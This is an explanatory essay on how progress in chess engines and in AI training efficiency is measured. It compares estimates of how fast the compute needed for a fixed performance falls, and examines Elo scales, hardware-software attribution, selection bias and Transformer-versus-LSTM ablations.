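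If a program starts at 2,000 points and gains 50 a year, about the historical rate, its odds of beating its original version double every 2.4 years, the time it takes to gain 120 points (400 × log₁₀ 2). Progress can also be measured by how much compute the original version would need to play as well as the current one. If each doubling of compute adds 60 points, a common rule of thumb, that amount doubles every 1.2 years.

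| Year | Elo rating | Odds against the original version | Compute the original would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2,300 | 5.6 to 1 | 32 times as much |
| 12 | 2,600 | 32 to 1 | 1,000 times as much |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 times as much |

The first measure is linear and the other two are exponential, with different doubling times. (The last column includes gains from both hardware and software.)

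Several of Felten's readers made this objection. In his next post for Princeton CITP, he still called Elo's scale the natural one, because the US Chess Federation sorts human players into classes 200 points wide, which is a convention. When a commenter replied that we can really only rank players from worse to better, Felten conceded that this was "arguably correct for chess".

The program reaches a fixed target on the same date whether the scale makes the trend linear or exponential. Suppose the needed capability is playing as well as a world champion rated 2,850. The program has 850 points to gain, which takes 17 years at 50 points a year. The odds scale also gives 17 years (7.1 doublings of 2.4 years each), as does the compute scale (14.2 doublings of 1.2 years each).

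The scale matters for Felten's argument about self-improvement, because the output of one round becomes the input to the next. Input and output then need the same unit, but in his chess graph the input is compute and the output is Elo points. Grace argues more generally that predictions about whether self-improvement would accelerate should probably use the same measure as the inputs. Measured in compute, progress in chess has been exponential, so the straight line in Elo points is weak evidence against an explosion. It isn't evidence for one either, because it doesn't show how much research each doubling took.

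Elo ratings also depend on who calculates them. *ELO progression measured by year* (2021) compares two rating lists for the best program of each year from 2006 to 2021. One list shows a gain of 585 points and the other 778, probably because their formulas treat draws differently. The gap is wider on the odds scale, where the gains are 29-fold and 88-fold.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

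Grace looked at progress in six areas: game playing, satisfiability solvers, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware. She warned that areas with good measurements may improve fastest, so her figures could overstate progress in software in general.

Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and she judged that hardware could account for about half. The data were very noisy, and her estimates of the gain from doubling processor speed ranged from almost nothing to 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware contributed between almost none and 30 of the 50 points a year. Nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, appeared. The Swedish association that keeps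 one of the main rating lists moved to faster computers at about the same time, so the jump on its list combines the effects of the better program and the faster hardware.

Thompson and colleagues give hardware far more credit. In their data, differences in compute explain 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. But later programs had both more compute and better methods, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of better methods to compute.

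Experiments can separate the gains due to software from those due to hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good experiment of this kind. He distinguished three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. To measure them, he wanted someone to run a new program on an old machine and an old program on a new one.

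In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could examine. The program's rating was about 3,400 at full speed and fell to 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop computer from 1994 could run 70 million, so with this software an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Hippke estimated the software gap at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

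The 1994 date could be off by two years, because Hippke had to convert search speeds to match the computers of each period. He also left the memory at modern levels. The result doesn't show that anyone could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had gained by running huge computations, since earlier programmers couldn't have run them.

For the other half, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) set Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows only that the gap was very large. A longer match of 1,911 games produced 18 draws and no wins for Rebel, putting it about 940 points behind. The ratings can now fill in all four combinations:

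| | Machine of about 1994 | Machine of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | about 2,690 |
| Stockfish | about 2,850 | about 3,630 |

The total gain is 1,215 points. If the program changes first, software adds 435 points (36 per cent of the total) and the new machine adds 780. If the machine changes first, hardware adds 275 points and the new program adds 940 (77 per cent). About 500 points appear only when both change, because new programs make much better use of fast machines. This is Christiano's third source of progress.

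These figures are rough because the old-machine result is for Stockfish 8, the new-machine result is for Stockfish 13, and Rebel's Pentium was faster than the 486. A fairer test would probably raise the 36 per cent figure, but it would be unlikely to make the two answers agree, since a program gains less from extra compute the more it already has. In a comment on Christiano's post, Hippke estimated that doubling compute adds about 300 points on very slow machines and about 30 after ten doublings.

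Measuring progress in compute avoids some of this trouble. The 2021 benchmarks also included matches between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, so software efficiency had doubled five times, or once every 1.6 years. Over the same period, good PC processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish, which is about three doublings, or one every 2.7 years.

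The same post attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in rating points to hardware, which looks too high. Eight times the compute gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. The post divides this by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on a public list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. But both gaps are between programs on comparable hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Total progress should also include the 189 points from hardware, which makes hardware's share 23 to 33 per cent.

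### Progress since 2021

Stockfish has kept improving, according to its developers' test results in *Useful data*. In very short games, of ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well. In games six times as long, it needs 16 times as much. The Chessprogramming wiki dates Stockfish 14 to July 2021, and version 17 followed a little over three years later, in 2024. Software efficiency thus doubled about every 15 months in the shorter games and about every ten months in the longer ones.

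The Elo gap between these two versions is much less stable. In the longer games, Stockfish 17 leads by 164 points if the games start from positions that favour one side, but by only 72 if they start from balanced ones. The lead is smaller from balanced positions because top programs now draw almost every game that starts from one, and draws pull the expected score towards one half. The Stockfish team gives the example of a match with 19 wins, two losses and 79 draws. The winner won more than nine times as many games as the loser, but its score of 58.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo points.

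Releases in 2026 show the same contrast. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17, or odds of 1.3 to 1. Yet when the two played each opening twice, once with each colour, version 18 won four times as many of these pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points and won over three times as many pairs as it lost.

Felten forecast in 2018 that the ratings of chess programs would flatten within a few years, as they neared the limit of perfect play. A program that plays some games without a mistake can't be far below that limit. If it errs in only half its games, it should score at least 25 per cent against a perfect opponent, which puts it at most about 200 points behind. Research by Ken Regan placed perfect play near 3,600, and the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500 and gaining 50 points a year.

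By one measure he was right. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), from the Swedish association, rates even its tenth-placed program at 3,544, five points behind Stockfish 12. Some other lists have gone above 4,000, but they use different opponents, so their numbers aren't comparable. Near-universal draws are also to be expected close to perfect play. Yet the compute needed for a given standard of play was still falling quickly in 2024. Whether progress in chess has stalled therefore depends on whether the goal is to win more games from a normal start or to find the same moves with less compute.

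### Passing the human champion

Chess programs crossed the human range slowly, over 49 years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts them at a beginner's level of about 800 points in 1957. In 2006, Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish list, above the best human rating of the time, 2,851. The average gain over this period was 43 points a year, and progress continued for at least another 14 years.

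Chess programs' ratings did not jump when the programs overtook the best human players. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no sudden advance between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years and came after programs had overtaken the best humans.

The change seemed much more abrupt to onlookers. For most of those 49 years, professionals had no reason to care whether the best program was rated 1,200 or 1,800, because they would beat it either way. The chess master David Levy said that until 1977 there had seemed "no point in my playing a formal challenge match" against a program. A program that gains 50 points a year takes 28 years to get from 800 to the professional level of about 2,200, but only 13 more to match a champion rated 2,850.

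The last stretch looks even faster to people who only notice who wins. Against that champion, the program's expected score would be 9 per cent eight years before drawing level, 36 per cent two years before, and 64 per cent two years after. The program therefore goes from underdog to favourite within four years, and a single match can make the change public in a week. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, all six games sold out in a spectator studio that held about 500 people.

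Deep Blue also shows that spending more money can get a program to a threshold sooner. It used 480 special-purpose chess chips to examine 200 million positions a second, and it won nine years before programs on the Swedish association's ordinary computers passed the best human rating. According to Thompson and colleagues, its designers planned the hardware they would need using a rule that a tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points.

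## Image and language models: the falling cost of a fixed score

To measure how much compute newer chess software saves, an experimenter can give an old program extra time until it plays as well as a new one. AI models that learn from data need a different comparison because they get their abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model makes good predictions. Researchers therefore choose a test score and compare how much training compute developers needed to reach it in different years.

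In the simplest version, a researcher collects the release date, training compute and score of as many models as possible. The researcher then chooses a score, keeps each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and plots compute against release date. Suppose developers first reached 70 per cent on a test in January 2023 with 10²⁴ operations, then in January 2024 with 10²³ and in January 2025 with 10²². The compute needed fell tenfold a year, so it halved about every 3.6 months.

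In practice, companies often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy within a year or two, so only a few models are available for any one score. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²) in a year. To avoid depending on a few pairs of models, some researchers fit one equation to all the scores, dates and compute figures together, but the result then depends on the equation they choose.

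### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 AlexNet study is the classic use of the fixed-score method. It found that the training compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt published image-recognition networks themselves, but they tracked only one score, which the best networks of 2019 had long since passed.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted an equation to results on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Hernandez and Brown had also used. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of four to 25 months. This is a 2.5-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.4-fold to eightfold. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months is well inside the interval, so the two studies don't conflict.

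### The loss equation

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study that Anson Ho co-led, applied the same approach to text. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or 3.0. At one in ten, the loss is 2.3.

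The study starts from a scaling law, an empirical rule for how the loss falls as developers build bigger models and train them on more text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.37, for example, doubling the text cuts the second term by 23 per cent.

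Better methods let a developer reach the same loss with fewer parameters or less text. To capture this, the study multiplies N and D by factors that grow with the date, Y, counted from a reference year, Y₀:

L = E + A/(N × e^(*a*(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D × e^(*b*(Y − Y₀)))^β

Here *a* is the yearly rate at which methods make better use of parameters, and *b* is the same rate for text. A method that doubles the first factor is worth as much as doubling the number of parameters. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the savings on parameters and text multiply, and their rates add up:

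halving time for compute = ln 2 ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If *a* and *b* were both 0.52, the compute needed would halve every eight months.

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models tested on one of three standard text datasets. They had enough information to use 231, from 2012 to 2023, and for the main analysis kept at most three from any one paper. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Most versions set E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

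"Algorithmic progress in language models" reports, as its main result, that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent interval of about two to 22 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The paper's preferred version of the equation, taken alone, gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

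### An exponential by assumption

The date enters the equation only through the two exponential factors, so the fit has to produce a constant halving time however progress actually happened. If methods had stayed the same from 2013 to 2018, improved 64-fold overnight and then stayed the same until 2023, an exponential fitted to models spread evenly over those ten years would show the required compute halving about every 13 months. The eight-month figure therefore estimates how fast progress was if it was exponential, and can't be used to show that it was.

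The researchers looked for changes of pace by letting the rate differ before and after the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the cutoff every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They warn that they could easily have missed smaller changes with their data. They also tried versions in which better methods change the exponents α and β, so that the saving depends on the size of the model. These predicted the left-out results about as well as the preferred version, so the researchers can't use the data to distinguish a steady exponential from some quite different kinds of progress.

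*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this procedure to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Algorithmic progress is the growth in performance that extra compute doesn't explain, so anything else that raises scores, such as cleaner training text, counts as algorithmic progress. The paper also argues that the usual equation is wrong because it ignores gains that depend on scale, and progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs.

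### Effective compute

Yearly growth rates for algorithms and hardware are often multiplied to give a single rate for effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three factors: each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten.

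*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew about 22-billion-fold. That is some 34 doublings, of which about 20 came from physical compute.

The 22,000-fold saving comes from extending a rate across model sizes at which nobody compared the methods. No comparison in the study's data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. To confirm the figure directly, someone would have to match a recent model using 2014 methods and 22,000 times the compute, or match a large 2014 model using recent methods and a 22,000th of the compute. The researchers doubt the second test would work, because some recent methods may do little for very small models, and older designs can even be more efficient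 at that size.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

The loss equation also treats all developers as equally efficient on any given date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds large differences between them. It analyses 809 language models from 2022 to 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, the methods that developers shared became 7.5 times as efficient, a gain of three to four times a year. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even after allowing for the date and the developer, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

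Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* how such differences can distort the estimated rate. A company usually tries its methods on small models before deciding how much to spend on a large one, so its budget depends partly on how good its methods are. The equation includes the budget but not the quality of the methods.

If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, their losses are low for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole reduction to text. This overstates the effect of text and leaves less improvement to attribute to the passage of time, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate can also be too high. A company with excellent methods may lead the market with a modest amount of text, while a weaker rival needs far more to keep up. Extra text then looks almost useless, so the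 equation attributes too much of the improvement to time.

The second error might be very large. When researchers trained models of different sizes with the same methods, they found that β was about 0.37. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated about 0.04, which would mean that doubling the text cuts the error by less than 3 per cent. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so using 0.37 would make progress about nine times slower and lengthen the headline halving time from eight months to six years. Whitfill calls this only a first pass, since the studies differ in many other ways. The 2024 study attributed its low β to the size of the models in its data.

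Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the dates and amounts of text from the 2024 study and setting efficiency in the use of text to double about every year and a half. The standard fit gave a doubling time of nine months when better methods were paired with less text (a correlation of −0.5), and about four years when they were paired with more text (a correlation of +0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much methods vary between developers, which Whitfill had to assume. Experiments that assign methods and budgets at random would avoid the bias, but they are expensive at the scale of leading models.

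### Higher estimates from newer models

Ho and colleagues, who combined many benchmarks into one score to get their sixfold yearly estimate, dealt with part of this problem. They measured the effect of extra compute only within families of models that a developer had trained with the same data and methods, so differences in method couldn't distort that part of the calculation. But they had enough data for just three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The estimated yearly fall in the compute needed is fivefold using the Llama family, fourfold using Llama 2 and 20-fold using Llama 3.1. They had no good explanation for why the last figure was so high, but found no good reason to exclude it.

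Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, considered 12 models too few to rely on and returned to the simplest version of the method. Scher took scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracked the least compute that had reached each level (5 points, 10 points and so on) between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and 57-fold in an average that gave more weight to levels with better data. The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year.

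A critic argued in the discussion below the post that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable. The critic suspected that the high average came from models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, the largest model in its family. The average dropped from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 200-fold.

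Scher's figures differ from earlier ones partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This rate matters to governments that want to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach by monitoring large computing clusters, the concern of *The Closing Window* (2026). Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed fixed. Catching up can be much faster, because followers already know the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's answers. An argument that software will soon reach a capability that no system yet has depends on the frontier rate.

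### The price of a fixed score at run time

After training a model, a developer still has to pay for the compute the model uses to answer questions. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) applied the fixed-score method to this cost in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year.

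Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies compete. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run. They then divided the yearly fall in price by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, which left a gain of roughly threefold a year from better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their result for one test of graduate-level science questions as 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

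This is close to the 2.8-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed loss, but the two figures may agree by chance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the two falls have different causes, and that run-time costs fall mainly because developers use their best models to train small, cheap ones.

Developers can also cut running costs by training a small model on far more text than usual, until it does as well as a larger one. By one estimate that Tadepalli cites, using 10 to 100 times as much compute in training cuts the compute needed to run the model about tenfold. Running costs then fall even though training has become less efficient.

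The training compute needed to reach a given score can also fall while the user's bill rises. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, but it was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers at a similar price per token.

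### Post-training, distillation and tuning to tests

Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pre-training). They then train it further (post-training), for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Post-training has become a major source of progress. According to an estimate listed in the Epoch AI newsletter, the early "reasoning" models, which learned to work through a problem before answering, used training compute about ten times as efficiently on some science and mathematics tests.

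*Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out gains from post-training because it covers only pre-training. Studies that use benchmark scores include these gains but usually leave out the compute that produced them, since companies rarely publish it. Scher believes that post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models in the 2023–2025 data. If so, the omission hardly matters for those models. It would matter for Grok 4, whose developer used a lot of compute for post-training. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the training compute they appear to save is used at run time instead.

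Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. But BERT had to be trained first so that DistilBERT could imitate it, and training both took 103 per cent of the compute used to train BERT alone.

Whether to count the larger model's compute depends on the question. A company that wants to match an existing model can leave it out, and Scher includes distilled models for this reason. A company trying to build the best model so far has no better model to copy. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute of its own final training run, and compute spent on a larger model could distort that relationship. Distillation also makes effective compute misleading. Anson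 Ho points out that if a distilled model matches its teacher with a thirtieth of the compute, the same method given the teacher's full compute would not produce the far better model one might expect, because the gain came from having a better model to learn from.

Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching improvement in ability. Developers may train on material that resembles a popular test, or the test's questions may end up in the training text. Newer models have had more opportunity for both, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score appears to fall faster than the compute needed for the underlying ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that shared methods improved 11-fold on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on the broader MMLU-Pro, and suggests that some developers had targeted mathematics. Anson Ho thinks this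 problem exaggerates progress only somewhat, because the models' gains partly carry over to other tasks.

The choice of test can have a similar effect without any tuning. The index Scher used includes tasks that require a model to operate software tools. Older models score badly on these tasks partly because hardly anyone trained models to use such tools in 2023.

### Estimates made in 2026

Anson Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the training compute for a given capability, including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to 50-fold. He presents this as a judgement that might change from day to day. He also gives a reason to doubt it. Tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' designs don't look different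 enough to explain that. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from methods that save more compute as models grow.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 suggests a slower rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000, and that by early 2026 a program called nanochat could train a model for $73 that got the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about six in this roughly 600-fold fall, which leaves a factor of 100 for software in the broadest sense, including better training text. Over seven years, that is slightly less than a doubling every year. This is only one case, and leading models passed GPT-2's level of performance long ago, but both endpoints are real training runs with known costs.

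The most recent estimate, Tadepalli's from late October 2026, is 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli calculated it for a model of how AI might speed up AI research, using a weighted average of four earlier results. The run-time figure from *The Price of Progress* has half the weight. The other half is split equally among the 2024 language-model study, Erdil and Besiroglu's work on images, and an estimate of the gains that do not depend on the size of the training run.

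This average contains no new measurements, and the data behind it end in November 2025. It also depends on including the last of the four results, which is only about 9 per cent a year. The other three average about threefold a year.

The table compares the estimates for language models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a statistical model whose data reflect some post-training as well as pre-training.

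| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Loss equation, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 (90%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical model | 3.6-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score, with the effect of compute taken from three model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (95%, across families) |
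| Scher (2025) | Least compute at each score, plus earlier studies | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI (2026) | Judgement based on earlier studies | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Weighted average of four results, half of it from run-time prices | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |

The intervals overlap, but the central estimates lead to very different forecasts. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about seven and a half years at Tadepalli's rate, three years at Anson Ho's and a little over two at Scher's. If Whitfill's ninefold correction applied in full to the 2024 study, the same gain would take about 60 years.

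## Why software gains have kept pace with hardware

Computing became about a million times cheaper over four decades, its cost halving every two years. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson, relying partly on a draft of Grace's survey of six areas, pointed out that algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate well within a factor of two of that. He thought the similarity needed explaining because the two are developed so differently. Chips come from huge companies that coordinate closely and do most of their research in-house, while algorithms come from many scattered specialists who mostly work on their own kind of problem and copy each other's tricks.

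Hanson considered four causes that hardware and software progress might share. Perhaps all digital technologies improve quickly because engineers can reason about them formally, but many don't improve quickly. Perhaps better software tools speed up work in both fields, though people describing progress in either field rarely attribute much of it to tools. Perhaps better algorithms drive progress in hardware. One reader supported this idea by noting that chip makers need elaborate software to lay out circuits and find defects. Hanson leaned towards the reverse, that better hardware drives progress in algorithms.

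Faster hardware could improve software in two ways. It lets researchers try more ideas, some of which work. It can also make a known but demanding method worth using. For example, a method that takes 1,000*n* steps is faster than one that takes *n*² only above 1,000 items, but at a million items it is 1,000 times as fast. As machines improve and people tackle larger problems, they switch to the 1,000*n* method and gain more from it each year, even though both methods are old.

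Hanson predicted that if hardware drives software, parallel algorithms would keep improving while sequential ones slowed down, because chip makers had turned from raising clock speeds to adding cores. Linear programming fits this prediction fairly well, since its algorithms stalled for about a decade after clock speeds levelled off, and the newest solvers use methods that suit graphics processors. Mixed-integer solvers fit less well, because they kept improving even though they rely on linear programming.

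The coincidence is also less general than it looked in 2013. Compiler improvements take decades to double program speed, and almost half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey barely improved. The remaining question is why software kept up with hardware in some fields. Language models are a good test case because developers have used far more compute each year and researchers can still train the old designs.

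### Removing one improvement at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team mostly at MIT, investigates which methods produced the 22,000-fold reduction in training compute estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

The team first ran ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time. They used a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

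| Component | What it does | Compute saved by the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescales the numbers that pass between layers | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser | Sets how training adjusts the parameters | 1.67-fold |
| Positional encoding | Marks the order of the words | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function | Sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | 1.17-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05-fold |

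The individual gains were small, and their combined effect was less than their product. Multiplied together, and including the earlier switch to Transformers, they should have reduced the compute the modern model needs by a factor of 21.7 compared with its predecessor. The measured factor was 7.9, or three doublings instead of almost four and a half. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so this test would exaggerate how much the modern engine contributes.

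Including rough estimates from other research for three improvements that the team didn't test (twofold, threefold and 1.6-fold) brings the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similarly modest 3.5-fold gain from three improvements combined in a model with 165 million parameters.

### Advantages that grow with compute

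The team then asked whether some improvements save more in larger training runs. Before Transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks called LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token in its input directly. The team trained both types at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

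loss − 1.9 = *a* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove. The exponent α measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. Switching to Transformers changed α substantially, while the later components hardly changed it.

The saving depends on scale because the slopes differ. To match an older-style Transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.089 ÷ 0.067), or *C*^1.33. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of these two amounts, so it grows as *C*^0.33 and roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the modern Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers typically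 used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more text. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase into the model. With 100 times as much compute, a developer would use about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 the "Chinchilla" paper found that both should grow equally, so each would increase tenfold. The mistake mattered little when training runs were small. By the MIT team's formula, correcting it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² (the team's figure for 2023) and about 18 at 10²⁴.

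At the 2023 level, the team reconstructs a total saving of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is easier to divide the credit by counting doublings:

| Change | Saving | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |

Two changes thus account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed progress. (The first row assumes that developers still divided compute in the way Kaplan recommended, so it leaves out the gain in the second.)

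### Exponential progress without new ideas

If every developer had switched to Transformers in 2017 and nobody had improved the methods again, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would still have grown as compute increased. With compute growing at its historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, that advantage grows by 63 per cent a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

| Year | Compute used (2017 = 1) | Efficiency relative to an LSTM | Efficiency relative to the 2017 Transformer |
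|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 17 | 205 | 1 |
| 2021 | 280 | 540 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,800 | 1,400 | 1 |

For the same models, software efficiency doubled every 17 months when measured against LSTMs but did not improve at all when measured against the 2017 Transformer. If developers had stopped adding compute in 2021, the third column would have stayed at 540.

The paper gives a real example of this dependence on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts model is a Transformer that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The paper treats its saving over an ordinary Transformer as a constant factor of two. As compute grows, a series of such models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but does not improve relative to ordinary Transformers. A forecaster could therefore be certain that the improvement relative to LSTMs will continue and still have no reason to expect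 better methods than today's.

This undermines the sixth assumption of the argument for sudden advances, that someone has separated out hardware's contribution. Dividing the total gain by the growth in compute isn't enough, because part of what remains also came from compute. It also supports Hanson's second mechanism, that bigger machines make existing methods more valuable. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run, the team finds that methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Moore's law gives 32-fold over ten years, so software may not have kept pace with hardware at that scale.

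"Hardware" here means the amount of compute that AI developers use. That amount has grown mostly because of larger budgets and less because of better chips, and budgets can stop growing for reasons unrelated to engineering.

### How firm the reconstruction is

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated saving. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value, the total saving would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the saving.

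The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but very little published work covers large LSTMs, and better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. The estimate of the rebalancing gain relies on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models.

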